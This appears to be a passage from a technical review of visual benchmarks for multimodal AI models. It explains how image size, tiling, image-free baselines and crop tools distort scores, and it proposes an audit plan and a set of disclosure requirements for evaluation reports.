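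In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making the changes themselves. They edited a web page's code to change one visual property of one element, such as its colour, border or letter spacing, and took screenshots before and after. They kept a pair only if the pixels changed inside that element and nowhere else. The test has 3,900 such pairs, covering 13 properties at three levels of difficulty, and 500 pairs of identical screenshots. The models had to list any differences between the two screenshots in each pair.

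The table gives results for five of the 13 models, in per cent.

| Model | Easy changes found | Hard changes found | All changes found | Identical pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.5 | 22.7 | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.2 | 18.6 | 36.4 | 87.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2 | 21.8 | 31.2 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8 | 12.2 | 30.5 | 99.6 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 4.7 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 100.0 |

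Even the best model missed about three in five changes. The identical pairs are needed to interpret the scores, because a model could find more real changes simply by reporting changes more often. InternVL3.5, by contrast, recognised every identical pair but hardly ever reported a real change.

Detection rates varied greatly between properties. The best model found 87.0 per cent of changes in how a row of items was aligned and 70.3 per cent of changes in wording, but no model found more than 26.7 per cent of changes to colour gradients. The median model found 4.0 per cent of changes to line spacing. Neither the number of changed pixels nor the distance between the two screenshots' CLIP vectors predicted which properties were hard.

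Shrinking the screenshots probably didn't cause the misses for Claude or GPT, because at 1,280 × 800 pixels they were within both services' default limits. But some changes were tiny. A hard change in letter spacing is 0.06 of the font size, or about one pixel between letters in 16-pixel text.

DiffSpot also uses a list, but the list contains properties that its designers could change in code rather than objects that annotators happened to name. When a model doesn't report a change, DiffSpot doesn't show whether the model failed to perceive it or perceived it and left it out of the answer.

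## How image settings and unused images distort capability scores

A score on a visual benchmark depends on the image settings as well as the model. In Vohra and Xu's test of small details, GPT-6.1 Sol ranked sixth of seven models with the original files, mainly because OpenAI's service rejected many of them. It ranked first of six when the models received tiles instead. On the satellite and aerial images, it scored 36.2 per cent with the original files and 84.6 per cent with the two-step zoom.

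Scores can also be misleading because a model can answer many of the questions without the image, or because the benchmark doesn't test simple visual skills.

### The same questions at different image sizes

In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,200 questions about large images. They shrank each image to 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side. The table gives accuracy in per cent at four of these sizes.

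| Model | 112 pixels | 448 pixels | 896 pixels | 1,344 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.0 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 51.0 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2 | 53.2 | 59.8 | 59.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.0 | 51.5 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 36.3 | 50.3 | 55.1 | 58.5 |

LLaVA-OneVision beat Qwen2.5-VL by 5.8 points on the smallest images and trailed it by 6.1 points on the largest, so a tester could have put either model ahead by choosing the image size. All of these models are old now, and only this pattern is still of interest.

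To measure how unsteady a model is, Li and colleagues add up the changes in accuracy A between neighbouring sizes:

$$\mathrm{ACE} = \sum_{i=1}^{11} |A_{i+1} - A_i| .$$

A model can have a high ACE because its accuracy improves as images get larger, rather than because it fluctuates. MiniCPM-o's accuracy never fell from one size to the next, so its ACE of 22.2 points equals its improvement from the smallest images to the largest. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest ACE, 29.9 points, of which 23.7 were net improvement. Its accuracy fell only twice, by 3.1 points in total, and with 1,200 questions some of that could be chance. Most of the differences in Res-Bench therefore reflect detail that the smaller images lacked.

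*Can't Find Waldo* tests models on images that have been made larger without losing any detail. One set of tests enlarges each image by interpolation, and another places it on a larger white canvas. Ten open models answered 1,000 questions from five benchmarks, with images at 1.5 to 6 times their original size.

Extending the canvas in both directions lowered accuracy by at most 10 per cent. Extending it in only one direction lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 per cent, even though this adds fewer tokens, so the number of blank tokens can't be the main problem. The study attributes the problem to the image's unusual proportions, which give tokens positions that were rare in training. Some of the models also shrink a padded image to fit their limits, which removes detail from the photograph.

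The next table shows, for four of the models, what share of the originally correct answers stayed correct on average. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Original accuracy | Canvas extended one way | Canvas extended both ways | Image enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.4 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7 | 84.2 | 86.6 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 49.9 | 56.9 | 71.9 | 77.7 |
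| Pixtral-12B | 49.9 | 52.1 | 70.7 | 89.0 |

Pixtral handles enlargement best and a long canvas worst, while Qwen3-VL-8B does worse with enlargement. A test that varies size in only one way could rank either model higher, depending on which way it uses.

Some of these losses would occur even if image size had no effect. Suppose a model knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, guessing afresh on each attempt. It scores 50 per cent. On a second attempt, it would get only 75 per cent of its correct answers right again, because a third of them were lucky guesses.

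The same problem weakens the study's conclusion that only a small fraction of errors come from a real inability to reason. Llama got about half of the questions wrong with the original image, but it got 77 per cent of those right with at least one other version of the image. A model that guesses at random from four options has a 76 per cent chance of being right at least once in five attempts. Llama's answers were clearly unstable, but this doesn't show that it was able to answer those questions.

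### A difference of one pixel

Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, included a control for such chance changes. They made pairs of images that differ by one pixel in height or width. In some pairs, the extra pixel makes the model switch to a different number of tiles or a different token grid. In the control pairs, the extra pixel leaves the tiling and grid unchanged.

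Across seven open models and four benchmarks, answers within a pair flipped between right and wrong 5.6 percentage points more often when the tiling or grid changed. In one example, MiniCPM-V-4.5 had to find the number below the name "LOPEZ". A one-pixel change in height reduced the tiles from four to two, and the answer changed from 24 to 1.

The flips barely affect average scores. If a share p of answers changes from right to wrong and a share q from wrong to right, then

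$$\text{flips} = p + q, \qquad \text{change in score} = q - p .$$

When Lin and colleagues made Qwen3-VL-8B use the same token grid for both images in a pair, answer flips fell by 3 to 4 points, but accuracy changed by less than 0.4 points. A benchmark average can therefore stay stable even when many individual answers change, and someone asking about a single number plate depends on the individual answer.

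The researchers then examined 300 errors that they could correct by changing only the tiling or grid. In 59.3 per cent of them, the model could read the correct value from the same visual tokens when told which part of the image to read, so the information was readable but unused. The share among all errors may be lower, because the researchers selected errors that a different arrangement of tokens could fix, and because telling the model where to look makes the task easier.

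An intervention on LLaVA-NeXT supports their explanation. They stopped the text tokens from attending to the area with the answer. This changed 82.1 per cent of answers with the arrangement that had produced correct answers, but only 38.5 per cent with the arrangement that had produced errors, so the model had relied less on that area in the second case. When the prompt told the model what to read, the share of answers changed was about the same with both arrangements, at 71.8 and 74.4 per cent.

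The text size a model needs also depends on the task. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B's ability to recognise text stops improving once the text is 15 pixels high, but that the model needs 24 pixels to answer questions from the image as accurately as from text. In one comparison, a model scored 66.4 per cent answering from its own transcript and 55.7 per cent answering from the image it had just transcribed. Most wrong answers were other entries from the same transcript, so the model had read the words but picked the wrong ones. An eye exam with printed codes would not detect this failure.

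### High scores without images

*MIRAGE* tested how much benchmark scores depend on the images. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the questions of six benchmarks without the images, and the prompts didn't mention that anything was missing. On average, a model's score without images was 70 to 80 per cent of its score with them. This percentage ranged from 60 to 99 across benchmarks and was highest for medical ones.

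These figures are each model's score without the images divided by its score with them, so they don't mean that the models answered 70 to 80 per cent of the questions correctly. Chance also accounts for part of them. On VQA-RAD, a medical benchmark of yes/no questions, a model that scores 80 per cent with the images and 50 per cent by guessing at random without them has a ratio of 62.5 per cent, even if the questions contain no clues.

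There is good evidence that some questions contain clues to their answers. Researchers trained a small language model that can't process images on the public questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent. It had learned from more than 570,000 questions of the same kind, so its success shows that patterns in the text can reveal the answer, but not that other models use them.

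The score without images also depends on the prompt. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it usually did worse than when they did not mention that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. A tester who asks for a guess may therefore underestimate how many questions the model can answer without the images.

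### What an image-free baseline corrects

An obvious remedy is to subtract the image-free baseline, the score without images, from the score with them. Suppose a model can answer a share t of the questions from the text alone and a further share v only with the image. It guesses the rest and is right with probability g. Its scores with and without images are then

$$A = t + v + (1-t-v)\,g, \qquad B = t + (1-t)\,g ,$$

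and the difference is

$$A - B = v\,(1-g) .$$

Subtraction removes the questions that the model can answer from the text. It also removes part of v, because without the image the model would have guessed some of those questions correctly. Dividing by 1 − B corrects for this:

$$\frac{A-B}{1-B} = \frac{v}{1-t} .$$

The result is the share of questions that the model could answer with the image, among those it couldn't answer from the text.

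*MIRAGE* also describes a stricter correction called B-Clean, which deletes every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without the image. The table shows all three corrections applied to GPT-5.1. MedXpertQA-MM contains medical questions, and MicroVQA contains questions about microscope images. Figures are percentages, except the difference, which is in percentage points.

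| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Difference | Difference divided by 1 − B | After B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0 | 47.9 | 28.1 | 54 | 67.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5 | 43.9 | 21.7 | 39 | 41.1 |
| MicroVQA | 61.5 | 43.8 | 17.7 | 32 | 15.4 |

The corrections agree fairly well for MedXpertQA-MM but not for the other two benchmarks. B-Clean deleted about three quarters of the questions in each benchmark, many of them probably by chance. If three models guess independently from four options, at least one is right 58 per cent of the time. B-Clean can therefore delete a question even if nobody could work out the answer from its text.

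B-Clean can also push scores too low. MicroVQA questions have up to five options, so random guessing should give at least 20 per cent, but GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4 per cent on the 240 questions left after filtering. One possible reason is that a model often makes the same guess with and without the image, so removing the questions it guessed correctly without the image leaves those on which its guess is wrong. With so few questions, the low score could also be chance. *MIRAGE* recommends B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the filtering, and filtering changed their ranking on two of its three benchmarks.

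Like the white-canvas test in the first section, these corrections can't show how the model reached an answer when the image was present. Subtraction gives a model no credit for a digit that it read correctly but would also have guessed without the image.

The formula also assumes that the image never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. If it sometimes does, the difference is the number of answers gained minus the number lost. Reporting gains and losses separately would solve this.

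Finally, the difference doesn't measure how much detail the model needed, a gap that the pruning studies also exposed. To check this, a tester can compare the model's answers on the original image with its answers on a blurred copy, or on a copy in which only the relevant detail differs.

### Simple skills that benchmarks leave out

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested visual skills that require little knowledge or language, using 388 questions of 22 types. The best model scored 49.7 per cent and adults scored 94.1 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* identifies the best model as Gemini 3 Pro. The same model scored 81.0 per cent on MMMU-Pro in *MIRAGE*'s tests, so a good result on exam questions is weak evidence of these simpler skills.

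The Decoder gives scores of 34.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 14.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Some types of question were much harder than others. No model scored above 20.5 per cent at counting stacked blocks, a task on which people made no errors. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3 per cent at following a line through crossings, while most other models scored zero. Each type has fewer than 18 questions on average, so a single answer can change a model's score on that type by more than five points.

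These results are already out of date. In June 2026, the leaderboard site LLM Stats listed a score of 68.5 per cent for Kimi K2.6, an openly available model. If the conditions were comparable, the gap to adults had shrunk from 44 to 26 points in about five months. The leaderboard covered only four models, and newer ones may do better. Whether a model could crop the image or run code also matters, because a program that counts blocks or follows a line replaces much of the skill the test is meant to measure.

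BabyVision doesn't show where the failures occur. The lines and blocks are probably large enough to reach the encoder, but the connector may blur their positions, or the language model may be unable to follow a path that is hard to put into words. Locating the failures would take probes or interventions.

### Do zoom tools measure or compensate?

A crop tool compensates for the front end's limits by sending it a new image in which the target covers more tokens. The score then measures the model and the tool together. This is appropriate for a product that always includes the tool, but it may hide how little the model can perceive in a single view.

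In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated some of these effects. They wrote 300 questions about small details in crowded scenes such as bookshelves, maps and streets. Nine models answered under four conditions: with the question alone, with one view of the whole image, with a tool that returned crops, and with the same tool returning black images instead. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models.

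| Model | Question only | Whole image | Black crops | Real crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7 | 16.3 | 12.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 15.1 | 13.3 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 31.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.7 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 11.4 |

Black crops removed the whole benefit of the tool, so the models did not improve merely because they took more steps or thought longer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy was 44.0 points higher with real crops than with black ones, and 39.7 points higher than with no tool. The 4.3-point gap suggests that black images distract the model slightly, so the comparison with no tool is a better estimate of the practical benefit.

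On V\*Bench, the older test of small details that Vohra and Xu also used, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.1 per cent from the question alone, 84.3 per cent with black crops and 97.4 per cent with real ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that models can largely solve this benchmark without relying on the crops. This needn't mean that the models took a shortcut, because they still had the whole photograph, and many targets may have been large enough to see in it. An image-free baseline would show that the photograph matters on V\*Bench, but the black crops are needed to show how little zooming adds.

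Even in VisualNeedle, small size may not explain every failure. In 99 per cent of the questions, the target covers at most 1 per cent of the image. Gemini's default budget is 1,120 tokens per image, and a square target at that upper limit would span

$$S \approx \sqrt{0.01 \times 1{,}120} \approx 3.3$$

tokens per side, which should be plenty. Many targets are probably much smaller, but the large number of similar objects may be just as great an obstacle.

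Access to a cropping tool also doesn't guarantee that a model uses it well. GPT-5.4 requested 11 crops per question on average and gained 17 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro requested fewer than four and gained 40. With the tool, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 75 questions it had got wrong from the whole image alone, but it got 20 wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

A score with a crop tool combines finding the target with reading it. If a model crops the right area in a share c of the questions, answers a share r of those correctly and a share w of the others, its accuracy is

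$$A = c\,r + (1-c)\,w .$$

With w = 0.12, a score of 56 per cent could mean that the model finds 70 per cent of the targets (c) and reads 75 per cent of those correctly (r), or that it finds 55 per cent and reads 92 per cent of those correctly. The second model needs a better search method, while the first also needs to get better at reading crops. An auditor can measure r directly by supplying the correct crop, and c by recording which areas the model requests.

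A majority vote of three people was right on 63.0 per cent of the questions, not far above the best model. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the answers that didn't match the reference exactly, including its own, which may have raised its score slightly.

### A plan for covering sizes and crowding

A benchmark score is an average over whatever images someone happened to collect. An audit can instead fix the combinations in advance. Suppose it covers five kinds of content: printed text, objects, colours, positions and fine shapes. It shows each at four values of S, the number of tokens per target side, and at three levels of crowding, with one, ten or fifty similar items in view. This gives

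$$5 \times 4 \times 3 = 60$$

combinations, or cells. With S = 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, the targets for Qwen3-VL would be 8, 16, 32 and 64 pixels wide after resizing. The objects shouldn't all come from a standard list such as COCO's 80 classes.

Suppose the auditor wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model misses fewer than 5 per cent of the targets in a cell. If the true miss rate were 5 per cent or more, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be at most 0.95ⁿ. The smallest n that brings this below 0.05 is

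$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \right\rceil = 59 .$$

The model must therefore answer 59 independent trials per cell without a mistake, or 3,540 in all. The table shows how this number grows under stricter or more forgiving requirements.

| Requirement | Trials per cell | Trials in 60 cells |
|---|---|---|
| No misses | 59 | 3,540 |
| At most one miss | 93 | 5,580 |
| No misses, yes/no questions that the model could guess | 119 | 7,140 |
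| No misses, 95 per cent confidence for all 60 cells together | 139 | 8,340 |

The yes/no figure is higher because a model that perceives nothing still guesses correctly half the time. If perception fails in 5 per cent of trials, only 2.5 per cent of answers are wrong, and it takes more trials to rule out this lower error rate.

The last row matters if the auditor wants to claim that every cell is safe. With 59 trials per cell, a model whose true miss rate is 5 per cent in every cell would pass about three of the 60 cells by chance.

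The plan also often fails good models. A model that misses 1 per cent of targets has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 59 trials without a miss. Allowing one miss in 93 trials raises its chance of passing to 76 per cent.

Pooling all the cells would require much less testing, but it could hide the failures the audit is meant to find. A model that misses every target in two cells and none in the other 58 has an average miss rate of 3.3 per cent. If those two cells contain small text in crowded scenes, the model passes even though it is useless for reading distant number plates.

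The trials within a cell must also be independent, so the auditor has to vary the background, lighting, position and alignment with the patches. Treating nine image positions as separate categories would increase the plan to 540 cells and 31,860 trials. Drawing positions at random within each cell is usually more practical, but the result then holds only for the average across positions.

The audit also needs images without the target, or image pairs that differ only in the target, to catch models that report things that aren't there.

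Finding failures takes far fewer trials than ruling them out. If a model misses half the targets in a cell, the first miss takes two trials on average, and an auditor who allows no misses can stop there. The full number of trials is necessary only for cells where the model does well.

DiffSpot, Zhang and colleagues' test of whether models notice changes to web pages, has a similar structure, with 100 pairs for each of its 39 combinations of property and size of change. If a model missed none of the 100 changes in a combination, its miss rate there would be below 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Even the best model missed far more than that, so the test is useful for estimating the miss rate for each combination, which 100 pairs do to within about ten percentage points.

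DiffSpot and the 60-cell plan vary different things. DiffSpot's three levels describe how much a property changes, such as letter spacing, but don't control how many tokens the changed element spans or how crowded the page is. If a model misses a change in a button's colour, DiffSpot's grid can't distinguish whether the change was too slight or the button too small. The 60-cell plan would miss a specific weakness such as line spacing unless the auditor had included it among the fine shapes. The median model hardly ever noticed line-spacing changes in DiffSpot.

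In DiffSpot, average detection rates differed by only 7 points between the easiest and hardest of 15 kinds of website, but varied far more between properties. Adding more properties would therefore improve coverage much more than adding more kinds of website.

### What an evaluation should disclose

Readers can interpret a visual score only if they know how the model received the images and what help it had. The table lists what an evaluation report should state, with an example of how much each item can matter.

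| Information to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Image size after resizing, resolution setting and number of visual tokens | GPT-4o scored between 42 and 57 per cent on Res-Bench, depending on image size |
| Rejected images and how they count | GPT-6.1 Sol scored 50.7 per cent with rejections counted as errors and 79.0 per cent on the accepted images |
| Tiles, crop tools and the number of calls | Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16 per cent on VisualNeedle without a crop tool and 56 per cent with one |
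| Any pruning or merging of visual tokens | Pruning can ruin localisation and barely change other scores |
| Score without images and the exact prompt | GPT-5.1 scored 76 per cent on MMMU-Pro with images and 48 per cent without |
| Reasoning mode | Two versions of Qwen3-VL-235B found 5 per cent of DiffSpot's changes without extended reasoning and 19 per cent with it |
| Size of the targets in tokens and number of similar items | Qwen3-VL-8B recognises text at 15 pixels but needs 24 to answer questions from it equally well |
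| How often a one-pixel resize changes the answer | Flips are 5.6 points more frequent when the resize changes the tiling or token grid |

Testers can supply most of this without the vendor's help. They know the size of their files and which tools they allowed, and they can often work out from the number of billed tokens how far the service shrank an image. If they also publish the original files, the model version and the date of the test, others can repeat the test after the vendor changes its rules. For models with a crop tool, testers should also publish the coordinates of every crop, so that readers can check whether any crop covered the relevant part of the image.
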